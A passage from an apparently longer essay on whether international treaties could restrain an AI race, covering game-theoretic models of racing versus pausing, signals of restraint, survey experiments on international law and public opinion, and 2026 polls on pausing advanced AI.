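| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score from restraint | 3p | 3p | 3p |
| Expected score from racing | p + 1 | 3p + 1 | p |
| It prefers restraint if | p is above 0.5 | never | p is above 0 |

A cautious country is like the voter who would back a pause if China paused too. When the probability p that its rival will show restraint is 0.4, restraint scores 1.2 and racing 1.4, so the country races. If a treaty raises p to 0.7, restraint scores 2.1 and racing 1.7, so the country chooses restraint even though its preferences haven't changed.

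If both countries are cautious, each also has to guess what the other expects. Two governments that expect a race will race, which confirms their expectations, and the same is true of restraint. Publicly signing a treaty can move them from racing to restraint because each government sees the other commit and knows that the other has seen it do the same. Simmons and Hopkins describe treaties as the most formal "language" governments have for persuading others that they will keep their word. A non-binding declaration could have the same effect if both governments believed it, but for AI their belief would depend heavily on whether they could check each other's compliance.

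If both countries are tempted, changing their expectations of each other can't produce restraint. Racing scores one point more than restraint for every value of p, so even a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty could still produce restraint by penalizing violations. If sanctions and lost reputation took 2 points from a country that raced, whatever its rival did, racing would score 3p − 1, one point less than restraint. As Downs and colleagues would predict, a larger gain from racing alone would require a larger penalty.

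In the last column, fear of a catastrophe has lowered both scores for racing, which is a change of preference. The country now prefers restraint as long as there is any chance that its rival will restrain itself too.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, develops this kind of reasoning into a more detailed model of a race to superintelligence between two states. Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses takes the fullest precautions and progresses more slowly, but it may still reach superintelligence first. The model is therefore a better guide to a temporary moratorium than to a permanent ban.

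The outcome depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 if losing the race safely is as good as winning it to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measures how bad a catastrophe would be for both states on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A C of 5 means that a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good.
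- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it. When it is low, a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

Roussel and his colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced and none if it has paused. They base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, though they acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

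In the model, if two evenly matched states both pause, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, for an expected value of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, but if it wins, it also runs the 15% risk. Racing is the better choice unless C is above about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, pausing cuts the state's chance of winning to 18% and leaves most of the danger in place, so it makes sense only if C is above about 8.9.

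These thresholds separate three of the four "worlds" in the model. In Preemption, where C is below 1.6, both states race whatever they expect the other to do. In Trust, where C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race otherwise. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 8.9, both pause regardless. The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state has a large lead. If the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

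A treaty that changed only expectations would therefore matter only in the Trust world. In Preemption and Subversion, at least one state would race even if it were sure of its rival's restraint, and in Safe Harmony no state would need the reassurance. The other variables move the boundaries between worlds. For evenly matched states, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, while doubling σ instead reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2. But once those variables are given, a state's estimate of the cost C, accurate or not, determines which world it is in, and C has no upper limit.

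These thresholds depend on the assumption that racing carries a 15% risk. If the risk is 5%, the first pair becomes about 2.9 and 5.2, so Trust covers a much narrower range. A lower risk makes catastrophe less of a deterrent, but in this model it also means that racing gains less speed, because the same number sets both. Real developers might gain a lot of speed from a small risk, or very little from a large one.

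The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to look closely at the claim that perceived costs are rising. The evidence is open letters, polls and government steps such as a network of national safety institutes and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. None of those government steps limited development. A government can set up an institute to test AI models and still perceive the cost of catastrophe as well below the level at which it would stop racing. The preprint describes the room for a moratorium as currently limited.

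The model also treats each state as a single player that chooses once. The paper notes that an American president has to think about the next election, that a state that loses the race might carry on and build its own superintelligence, and that more players would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### Signals of restraint without a treaty

A country could try to change its rival's expectations without signing anything. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a related promise, in which the United States would commit not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it became able to. That promise would not limit AI development, but a government that promised to stop training larger models would face the same problem of convincing its rivals.

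A government that plans to break a promise can still make one, so words alone aren't enough to make a promise credible. One solution is a costly signal, which would hurt an insincere government too much to be worth sending. In "tying hands", for example, a government publicly stakes its reputation on a pledge, so that breaking it would hurt the government at home and abroad.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that powerful AI makes worse. The first is that power may shift. If breaking the promise could bring lasting dominance, an aggressive government might accept the restrictions now, wait until it had the technology and then renege, because the damage to its reputation would be small by comparison. The second is that the government may change, through an election or because its leaders become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. It is also unclear whether American voters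 would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries can punish a violator in later dealings, but only if the violator still needs them. A treaty that relies on reputation has the same problems.

A stronger signal, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, makes the promise hard or impossible to break. For a pause on training, a country might put the necessary chips under someone else's control. Weaker signals can still be useful because the rival doesn't have to be certain. Patell and Guest argue that a rival unsure whether AI could ever bring such dominance, or whether the United States would get there first, may need only a little reassurance. In the invented game, a cautious country at p = 0.45 needs only a little reassurance too.

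A unilateral pause on training would let the rival see the restraint, but whether the rival joined in would depend on its view of the danger. In the Trust world, a visible pause could be enough to start a mutual one, while in Subversion the laggard would use it to catch up. The pause might also reveal little about the frontrunner's intentions, since a country with a long lead can stop for six months without giving up much.

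### Where does the perceived cost come from?

Constructivists reply that these models leave out the most important step, which is how governments form their views of the payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence as given and leaves states' differing beliefs about that cost to future work. Governments have no established figure for it, so officials form a view from scientists, allies, campaigners and the arguments they hear in negotiations. Constructivists expect norms to spread through these same channels. If a treaty debate raised both governments' estimates of C from 1 to 3, two evenly matched states would move from Preemption to Trust, where a promise could start to work. Norms could also affect the winner's advantage, since losing a race to a friendly country is less frightening than losing it to an enemy.

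The evidence on Article VIII is consistent with this reply. Von Stein suggests that some countries' leaders may have "converted" to the IMF's economic views years before they signed, and that the IMF's main contribution may have been to promote the conditions that led countries both to sign and to comply. If leaders did change their minds before signing, that supports constructivists who emphasise persuasion, but it counts against the idea that the text of an AI treaty would persuade governments.

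One could still call a higher estimate of C a new belief rather than a new preference, but the two accounts predict different things whichever label is used. A treaty signed only by countries such as Brazil, Canada and Japan would give Americans little reason to expect restraint from China, so if it raised American support for limits, expectations about China would be a very unlikely explanation. They would probably be the explanation if support rose only when China signed.

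For governments, the best evidence would be internal assessments written before, during and after the negotiations, in which officials separately estimated how dangerous an uncontrolled system would be and how likely the rival was to keep its word. If only their confidence in the rival rose, the treaty worked through expectations. If only their estimate of the danger rose, the constructivists would have a better case, although a serious accident could also have raised it. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare the negotiating governments with others that knew about the same accident but took no part in the talks.

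## Does international law change public opinion?

Researchers can't assign treaties to governments at random, but they can use survey experiments to see how citizens respond to them. Over the past two decades, these experiments have covered torture, tariffs, air strikes, refugees and other subjects, usually by telling a randomly chosen group of respondents that a policy would violate international law. None of the experiments described here is about AI, but they test whether citizens see a policy differently once they hear that an international rule forbids it, which is a first step in the argument for an AI treaty.

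*Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, a 2021 review by Chilton and Linos, reports that arguments from international law and norms move opinion in the United States towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points, and that results elsewhere are more mixed. The range is only a rough guide, because the review's table includes one American experiment with an insignificant effect of 2 points and two with effects of 24 and 27 points. Both reviewers ran some of the experiments they reviewed.

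### What kind of rule persuades people?

In 2008, the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace asked more than 2,700 American adults whether the United States should use torture to interrogate captured combatants. A randomly selected group also read that torture would violate international law and that the United States had signed treaties forbidding it under any circumstances. According to *Who Cares if We Violate the Geneva Convention?*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of Wallace's 2013 article, 38% of this group approved of torture, compared with 44% of those who read nothing about the law. The legal information lowered approval by 10 points among liberals but had no detectable effect on conservatives. It had a larger effect on people who had also read that the prisoners were insurgents, or that the enemy was abusing American prisoners. Wallace thinks this suggests that knowing the law weakens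 the urge to retaliate.

A second survey, of 6,101 people in 2010, varied the obligation, precision and delegation of the rule against torture, the three dimensions that Abbott and colleagues use to measure how legal an agreement is. Obligation made no detectable difference. People who read that the United States had signed treaties against torture approved of it about as much as people who read only that torture went against general international values. Precision made the largest difference. Approval was 8 points lower when the agreement ruled out torture under any circumstances than when the agreement "might or might not" allow it. Delegation lowered approval by 5 points among people who read that an international court could prosecute American officials, compared with people who read that no court could. This time conservatives responded more than liberals. Precision lowered conservatives'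 approval by 9 points and delegation lowered it by 6. Among liberals, precision lowered approval by 4 points and delegation had no detectable effect.

If these results carried over to AI, a declaration with an exact limit on training might persuade Americans as well as a treaty would, and better than a treaty that only promised "safety". But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The vague version of the rule left open whether torture broke it at all, so the 8-point difference may reflect people hearing that the rule clearly forbids torture, rather than a preference for precise wording. The court may also have changed opinion by threatening American officials with consequences for breaking the rule, rather than by giving people a reason to agree with it.

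In 2016, Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg published a near-repeat of the first survey that found a smaller effect. Their experiment on 2,159 Americans used almost the same wording as Wallace's, but the prisoners were now people plotting against the government. Chilton and Linos put the effect of the legal information at 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the two sample sizes, a true effect of about 4 points would be compatible with both results.

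### People who have already made up their minds

*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012), a trade experiment, shows more clearly who responds to legal arguments. About 3,500 Americans recruited online read about an invented company that was losing customers to a cheaper European maker of metal brackets. Everyone read that import restrictions would save jobs at the company. Random groups then read one of three arguments against restrictions, or none. The first was that restrictions would violate free trade agreements and lead Europe to sue at the World Trade Organization, and the second was that they would cost jobs in construction. The third was deliberately empty, just an assertion that the costs would outweigh the benefits. After learning that the president had imposed the restrictions, everyone said whether they approved.

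| Argument against restrictions | Approved of the president's decision |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| Empty argument | 64.5% |
| Lost construction jobs | 67.5% |
| Broken trade agreements | 58.0% |

Only the treaty argument had a statistically significant effect, lowering approval by 11 points. But the empty argument lowered approval by about 4 points, so perhaps a third of the treaty argument's effect came from hearing any objection at all. Experiments that compare people who hear a legal argument only with people who hear no argument will tend to overstate the law's effect.

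The treaty argument lowered approval by 14 points among people with no opinion on free trade, but by only 5 or 6 among people who supported or opposed it. Chaudoin concludes that people with firm views care more about the policy than about whether it breaks a promise. These subgroup results are uncertain, because even the 14-point effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. His p-values also imply that the difference between that effect and the effect on supporters of free trade is only about as large as its standard error. However, a follow-up experiment produced a similar pattern. Chaudoin randomly chose half the respondents to answer questions linking trade with unemployment before they read about the brackets. The treaty argument lowered approval by only 2.4 points in this group, compared with about 10 points among the others.

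Putnam and Shapiro (2017), in *International Law and Voter Preferences*, found other limits. In September 2007, they asked 2,724 American adults about punishing Myanmar's government for forced labour, either through trade sanctions or by avoiding products that supported the regime. They chose Myanmar because few Americans knew much about it. Learning that forced labour violated international law raised support for punishment only if the abuses described were not too severe and punishment would not directly harm American strategic interests. It had no effect on respondents who read about especially brutal abuses, perhaps because they already wanted to punish the government.

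Few people have firm views on how much computing power a company should be allowed to use to train a model, so Chaudoin's findings suggest that a legal argument might sway many people at first, but probably fewer once parties and industries had taken sides. Putnam and Shapiro's result is more discouraging for a pause on frontier AI, because the usual objection to a pause is that it would harm American interests by letting China catch up.

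### Why would a legal argument work at all?

People may feel that their country has a duty to keep its promises or obey the law. They may worry that breaking a treaty would damage its reputation or provoke retaliation, or hope that the other side will keep a rule if their country does. They may also infer that a policy is harmful because governments agreed to forbid it. A sense of duty or a belief that the policy is harmful could change whether someone prefers racing to restraint. Reputation, retaliation and reciprocity depend on what people expect other countries to do, so they fit the rival account of treaties better. The main result of a typical experiment can't show which of these reasons changed people's opinions.

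Chilton (2014), in *The Influence of International Human Rights Agreements on Public Opinion*, tried to separate the effect of international law from the fear of foreign retaliation by studying solitary confinement in American prisons, where retaliation is hardly a worry. Of 1,859 people recruited online, some read that solitary confinement violated human rights, and others read that it violated a specific treaty the United States had signed. Only the reference to the treaty changed opinion. Support for reform was 4 points higher among people who read it than among those who read the general appeal to human rights.

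Chilton then asked about possible reasons for the treaty's effect. As Chilton and Linos describe the results, people who had read about the treaty were no more likely than others to want the country to honour its commitments or to call solitary confinement immoral, but they were more likely to think it fell short of international standards. This is some evidence against a sense of duty as the explanation. But reading about the treaty could have changed beliefs about international standards and support for reform separately, without one causing the other.

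Chaudoin tried putting the reason in the message itself. About 500 people were divided into four groups, one of which read no counter-argument. The other three read that import restrictions violated trade agreements, along with one consequence: the restrictions would mean "going back on our word", Europe would retaliate and hurt the American economy, or the World Trade Organization's court would rule them illegal. All three messages lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, although the effect of the broken-promise message narrowly missed statistical significance. With only about 125 people in each group, the results can't show which reason is strongest. Every message also mentioned the violated agreements, so people who read about the broken promise could still have thought of retaliation.

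The evidence on reciprocity comes from Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*. Respondents read about an American president bombing rebels who had taken shelter among civilians, in a conflict where the United States would probably lose an ally if it stopped. Chilton and Linos report that among 1,813 people recruited online, the argument that the bombing violated the laws of war moved opinion against it by 12 points. Adding that it was immoral made no further difference. Adding that the rebels had committed to follow international law brought the total to 16 points, so most of the effect didn't depend on what respondents knew about the other side. That is encouraging for the claim that legal rules matter in their own right, but few respondents would have felt threatened if the rebels had broken the rules. A rival that secretly kept training more powerful AI during a pause would be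 far more alarming.

Only one of these experiments comes close to isolating the effect of codification, and it concerns other countries' promises. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz described a foreign country that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used much more. Some of their 708 American respondents read that the country had "said" it would cut its use, while others read that it had signed a treaty promising to do so. The treaty raised support for trade sanctions by 14 points and for public criticism by 11. Both groups read about the same broken commitment, so the difference comes from its legal form. The treaty increased support for punishing a country that broke its promise, which is different from support for using less fuel. Similarly, a voter could favour sanctions on a country that broke an AI treaty while thinking the treaty's limits were foolish.

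### Legal duty or what other countries do?

When people hear that a policy violates a treaty, they may infer that it is illegal, that it is unusual, or both. A survey experiment in Japan in August 2020 tried to separate the two. It covered four practices that critics say violate treaties or that few other rich countries share: the requirement that married couples use one surname, commercial whaling, the lack of penalties for hate speech, and the death penalty. Respondents rated their support for changing each practice on a six-point scale. The researchers analysed 2,954 responses from four random groups:

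- One group read that the practice was said to violate an international agreement.
- Another read this and also that Japan's constitution requires the country to observe its treaties.
- A third read nothing about law, only that more than 80% of the developed countries in the OECD did not have the practice.
- The control group read only a description of the practice.

The figures on other countries did not significantly change opinion on any of the four issues. Mentioning the treaty alone raised support for penalising hate speech by 0.13 points. Mentioning the constitution as well raised support for separate surnames by 0.16 points and for ending whaling by 0.20 points. An effect of 0.20 is equivalent to one respondent in five moving up one step and nobody else moving. The researchers ran twelve comparisons, so some were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this,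 only the whaling result remained significant.

The researchers conclude that citizens respond to legal obligation and not to common practice, which is somewhat stronger than their results support. Most of the legal messages also had no clear effect, and two effects don't necessarily differ just because only one is statistically significant. The constitution may also have had its own authority that had little to do with treaties. In the United States, Chilton and Versteeg found that telling people that torture violated the constitution didn't change their views, although most Americans may have known that already.

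Earlier American research by Linos also found that other countries' practices have little effect on opinion. Chilton and Linos report that in her experiments on health insurance and paid maternity leave, a United Nations recommendation moved opinion about 10 points more than either the fact that most developed countries had such policies or the advice of American experts. The recommendation wasn't binding, so legal duty can't explain its effect. People may simply have trusted the UN to know what works, or they may have taken the word "recommends" as a judgement in favour of the policy, which the figures on other countries didn't include.

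Governments may copy their peers during a norm cascade, but the Japanese and American results suggest that voters are less influenced by other countries, at least when they learn only what those countries do and not what those countries think of them. An AI campaign that told voters how many countries had limited training would probably be less effective than one that cited a rule or an institution they respected. The evidence is mixed on whether that rule has to be binding. Wallace and Linos found that non-binding standards work too, while the Japanese results tentatively suggest that treaties with a clear place in domestic law work better.

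### When citing the law backfires

Outside the United States, the same kind of message has moved opinion both towards and away from the position that international law or institutions supported. The table shows the main results that Chilton and Linos collected, with positive numbers for movement towards that position.

| Country | What the message added | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | The UN had proposed the reforms to women's rights | +11 |
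| India | The government broke treaties when it repressed opponents | +8 |
| India | Limiting refugee entry conflicts with international law | +5 |
| Australia | Limiting refugee entry conflicts with international law | +3 (not significant) |
| Argentina | The government broke treaties when it repressed opponents | 0 |
| Israel | The government broke treaties when it repressed opponents | −4 |
| Turkey | International law requires the country to host refugees | −6 |
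| Kyrgyzstan | The International Criminal Court would investigate at home, not abroad | −10 |

The Turkish result is the clearest case of backlash. In 2017, Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree asked Turkish citizens about a proposal to start returning refugees. Citing the Refugee Convention, the 1951 treaty on how states must treat refugees, lowered support for hosting them, mainly among less educated supporters of the ruling party. Turkey hosted more refugees than any other country, so respondents may have resented outsiders telling them to do more. They may also have taken the Convention as a sign that more refugees would come, and objected to that rather than to the law.

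The same paragraph about broken treaties raised disapproval of the government in India and lowered it in Israel, which is good evidence that the setting matters. The Kyrgyz result is different because both groups were asked about the court, so the experiment measured how much less people liked an investigation when their own country was the target. Advocates of AI treaties could face the same problem, since people who like the idea of international inspectors may like it less when the inspectors would visit their own country's data centres.

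Chilton and Linos point out that in all three countries with negative results, international law was already a subject of political dispute and popular nationalist leaders had opposed it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three cases, and Chilton and Linos proposed it after seeing the results. The Japanese experiment found no significant backlash, even on whaling, where an international court had ruled against Japan in 2014 and the government had left the whaling commission in 2019. Supporters of Japan's ruling party didn't respond to any of the messages.

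In the refugee experiments in the United States, Australia and India, Anton Strezhnev, Beth Simmons and Matthew Kim also told some respondents that their leaders backed the restrictions. They found no sign that this weakened the effect of the legal message, which moved American opinion by 9 points. But a leader who backs a policy doesn't give voters a reason to doubt that it is illegal. A government could go further and say that the treaty doesn't apply, that the text is unclear, or that foreigners have no business interfering.

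In Wallace's second survey, people who read that the agreement "might or might not" allow torture approved of torture 8 points more than people who read that it plainly did not. This suggests that a government might cancel much of a treaty's effect on opinion by convincing its citizens that the treaty was ambiguous. An AI treaty that required "adequate safeguards" would be easy to dispute in this way, more so than one that set a numerical limit on training compute.

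### From a questionnaire to a political fight

All these experiments measured opinion within minutes of the message. At the end of Chaudoin's survey, which took most people under ten minutes, a third of those who had read the treaty argument could not pick it out of a list of four. This suggests that people may remember little of the argument later. People can keep an opinion after forgetting the reason for it, but none of these results shows that they did.

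Wallace's analysis of surveys that the Red Cross ran in eleven countries in 1999 provides some evidence on longer-lasting knowledge. People who knew more about the laws of war were less willing to accept violence against prisoners. But this knowledge was not randomly assigned, so the result may again reflect a selection effect. People who already cared about prisoners may have been more likely to learn about the Geneva Conventions.

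Respondents also had nothing to lose, since opposing the bombing in Chilton's experiment did not lose them an ally and opposing import restrictions did not lose them their jobs. The stories usually included some argument for the policy, such as the need for discipline in prisons, but nobody answered the legal claim. In a real campaign over an AI treaty, companies and politicians would answer it repeatedly, and would tell voters that the limits might mean fewer jobs, fewer medical advances or a weaker military.

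However, the experiments on torture understate how much the law has changed opinion over the years, because many people in the control group have already heard that international law forbids torture. For respondents who know this, the legal message is only a reminder. In Wallace's first survey, the basic version of that message changed civilians' views but not those of military veterans, who had probably learned the rules in training. No treaty limiting frontier AI exists, so news of one would be new to everyone and could have a larger effect. But the treaty would lack the support that the ban on torture has built up over decades, including court cases, military manuals and a widespread feeling that decent countries don't torture.

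Even a lasting shift in public opinion might not change policy. Chilton and Linos note that many of the policies already had the support of 40% to 60% of respondents, so a shift of a few points could change which side has the majority. But they add that an increase from 20% to 30% may make little difference to a government, and that politicians can ignore opinion on subjects that don't decide votes. There is less evidence on politicians' own views. In a study of German members of parliament, those who saw international law as legitimate responded most to information about violations, and they were spread across the parties. In Pakistan, elite respondents became much more likely to support women's rights proposals when they learned that the UN backed the proposals. An AI treaty might therefore persuade some legislators before it persuaded their voters.

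An experiment on an AI treaty could avoid some of these weaknesses by also telling respondents about the limits' drawbacks, presenting a critic's argument that the treaty doesn't apply, and surveying the same people again a month later. It would also need a comparison group that reads about an equally strict but non-binding limit. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether people were responding to the treaty or to the idea of a limit.

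## What do publics want on AI, and does a treaty change it?

Many Americans already want limits on AI, although no treaty requires any. In polls published between June and September 2026, 21% to 68% of Americans backed a pause or a ban on more powerful AI, depending heavily on the question asked. A treaty would probably change opinion by much less than that 47-point difference, since arguments from international law have usually moved American opinion on other subjects by 4 to 20 points.

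### Why support for a pause ranges from 21% to 68%

The lowest figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in June and mostly asked them to choose between two policies. The highest figure comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm that asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, as Common Dreams reported. Two other polls fall in between. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news organisation Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University ran the other poll itself and released it on 30 September as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

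| Poll | Policy | Alternative | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |
| Politico | Pause further development to reduce the risks | Continue development for its benefits | 48% |
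| AI Policy Institute | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI until a new regulator has set rules, and ban superintelligence permanently | Oppose the bill | 68% |

The two results from the AI Policy Institute are the most revealing, because the survey compared the same ban with different alternatives. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute found a smaller shift on local data centres. 57% wanted to ban data centres from their area when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety rules. The institute concludes that voters who choose a ban are mostly rejecting an unregulated industry, which seems right.

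Support for standards can overlap with support for a ban. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which, taken literally, is a conditional ban on superintelligence. Since 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% of voters must have given both answers. Those answers can be consistent, because the standards on offer included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, and if no company can meet such a standard, it works as a ban. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, so the 82% is probably too high.

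Voters who choose to stop AI development until its safety can be evaluated may also disagree about how long that would take. One may expect safety checks to take three months, and another may think no check could ever be good enough, so they would want very different treaties.

The Sanders–Casar question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so people who liked only one had to decide whether to accept both. Still, 63% of Republicans supported the bill despite its left-wing sponsors.

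Safety standards are more popular than any of these policies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans backed them "even if it slows down AI development". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports the network's September poll, similarly concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

A treaty could change these figures by changing the alternatives. If governments agreed to make safety testing compulsory, support for a ban might fall, because voters who had backed one for fear of having no rules would now have the policy they preferred. A researcher who tracked only support for a ban might conclude that the treaty had weakened the norm of restraint, even though it had given most people what they wanted.

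### Opinion in other countries

Politico's poll also covered Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Digi24, a Romanian news outlet, reported that across the six countries support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, while 30% to 40% wanted development to continue. The pause option included the statement that AI was already good enough, so some people may have chosen it more out of boredom with AI than fear of it. However, more than half of respondents in every country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity.

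Much of the research on opinion about AI comes from countries like these. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, cautions against generalising from them. People elsewhere seem more hopeful. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In another Public First survey, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries including India, Indonesia and Nigeria, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026).

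People who like AI may also want governments to regulate it. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that majorities in every region favor government regulation. Support was highest in Africa and the Middle East, where people were also the most positive about AI's benefits. But when Lundgren and Tallberg compared seven countries, they found the lowest, though still substantial, support for regulation in South Africa and India. Both findings could be right, because the surveys asked different questions and South Africa alone can't represent all of Africa.

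A pause would need China's participation, but there is little evidence about Chinese opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 2,036 people there in December 2025. Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of regulating AI in general, but they preferred safety to innovation only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. They preferred national regulation to international regulation. These answers don't show how many Chinese people would accept a pause, or whether more would accept one under an agreement with the United States. Some respondents may also have avoided answers that sounded critical of their government.

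### Rivalry with China and trust in international control

Americans care less about competing with China than about keeping AI under human control. The research centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a random-sample panel from 24 to 28 September, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

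AP-NORC asked respondents to rate each goal separately, whereas Politico's poll asked them to choose between safety and keeping up with other countries. Digi24 reported that 53% in Canada and the United Kingdom would let their country fall behind in AI to put safety first. Nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Canadians and Britons may be more cautious than Trump voters, but they also have less to lose by falling behind, because neither country leads in AI.

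The same Trump voters split almost evenly on a pause, with 44% for it and 40% against, while Kamala Harris voters favoured it by 58% to 28%. These gaps are much wider than those in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, where the parties differed by only a few points on most safety measures. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove that opinion polarised over the summer. If opinion did polarise, a treaty could persuade fewer people now than in June, because legal arguments in the trade experiments had less effect on people who already held a firm view.

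*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research organisation. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. The researchers then asked whom respondents would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above.

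The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who did choose a form of control, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues see this as support for collaborative oversight, even from a public that wants America to lead. But the question was about running AI systems, not limiting them. Someone might trust a multinational laboratory to operate a powerful model but not want foreign inspectors to decide whether an American company could train one.

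Sargent and colleagues also used a regression to relate people's choices to their other attitudes. Each extra point of concern about China leading in AI went with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" and about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms, but no detectable change in the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the importance of monitoring AI went with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership and about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government. These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a campaign made people more worried about China or about safety.

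Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment comes closer to a causal test. Across the seven countries, people were only about 3 percentage points more likely to choose an international proposal than a national one. Putting safety before innovation had an effect about four times as large. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents leaned toward national rules, and these are the two countries a frontier AI treaty would need most.

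The label appealed more for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace, perhaps because people see that one army's restraint depends on another's. It also appealed more to people who thought their country should cooperate to solve global problems, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. An AI treaty might therefore appeal most to people who already like international cooperation, which would limit how many new supporters it could win.

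Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with an elite group of people with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs. The elite group still put safety ahead of innovation, but less strongly. If officials resemble this group, the people who negotiate a treaty might doubt it more than voters do.

None of this shows what people would think of a treaty once particular countries had joined. "International" could mean a treaty that includes China, a club of allies or a body whose rules countries ignore. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. Mandatory testing before release, which needs no foreign partner, had 71% support. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries in which people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, and more trusted the European Union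 than the United States or China. People might therefore more readily accept a treaty that left inspections to national regulators, though a rival country would have more reason to doubt the results.

### Autonomous weapons

Few pollsters have asked about a treaty on frontier AI, but some have asked about one on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025 (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Respondents read a briefing and arguments on both sides, both reviewed by experts from each side. They then said whether the United States should work towards a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with an international agency to enforce it.

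One argument against the treaty was that enemies could gain an advantage if the United States and its allies limited themselves. Majorities of 60% to 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, but 74% still favoured the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. America's New Majority Project found that voters who hear only that China may take the lead in AI can move sharply towards faster development. The Maryland result suggests that many people can take a similar argument seriously and still want a treaty if they also hear the other side. The result doesn't show whether they thought enemies would obey the treaty.

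In March 2024, 81% had supported the same proposal. Over the same period, support for the programme's domestic AI proposals, such as government tests before AI can make important decisions about people, changed by 4 points or less. The decline was therefore apparently specific to the weapons treaty. The wars of those years are one possible cause, but the survey can't show what caused the decline. The UN Secretary-General was calling for a ban, but the United States opposed one and was developing its own autonomous weapons. If the international campaign raised American support, the effect was too small to prevent the decline.

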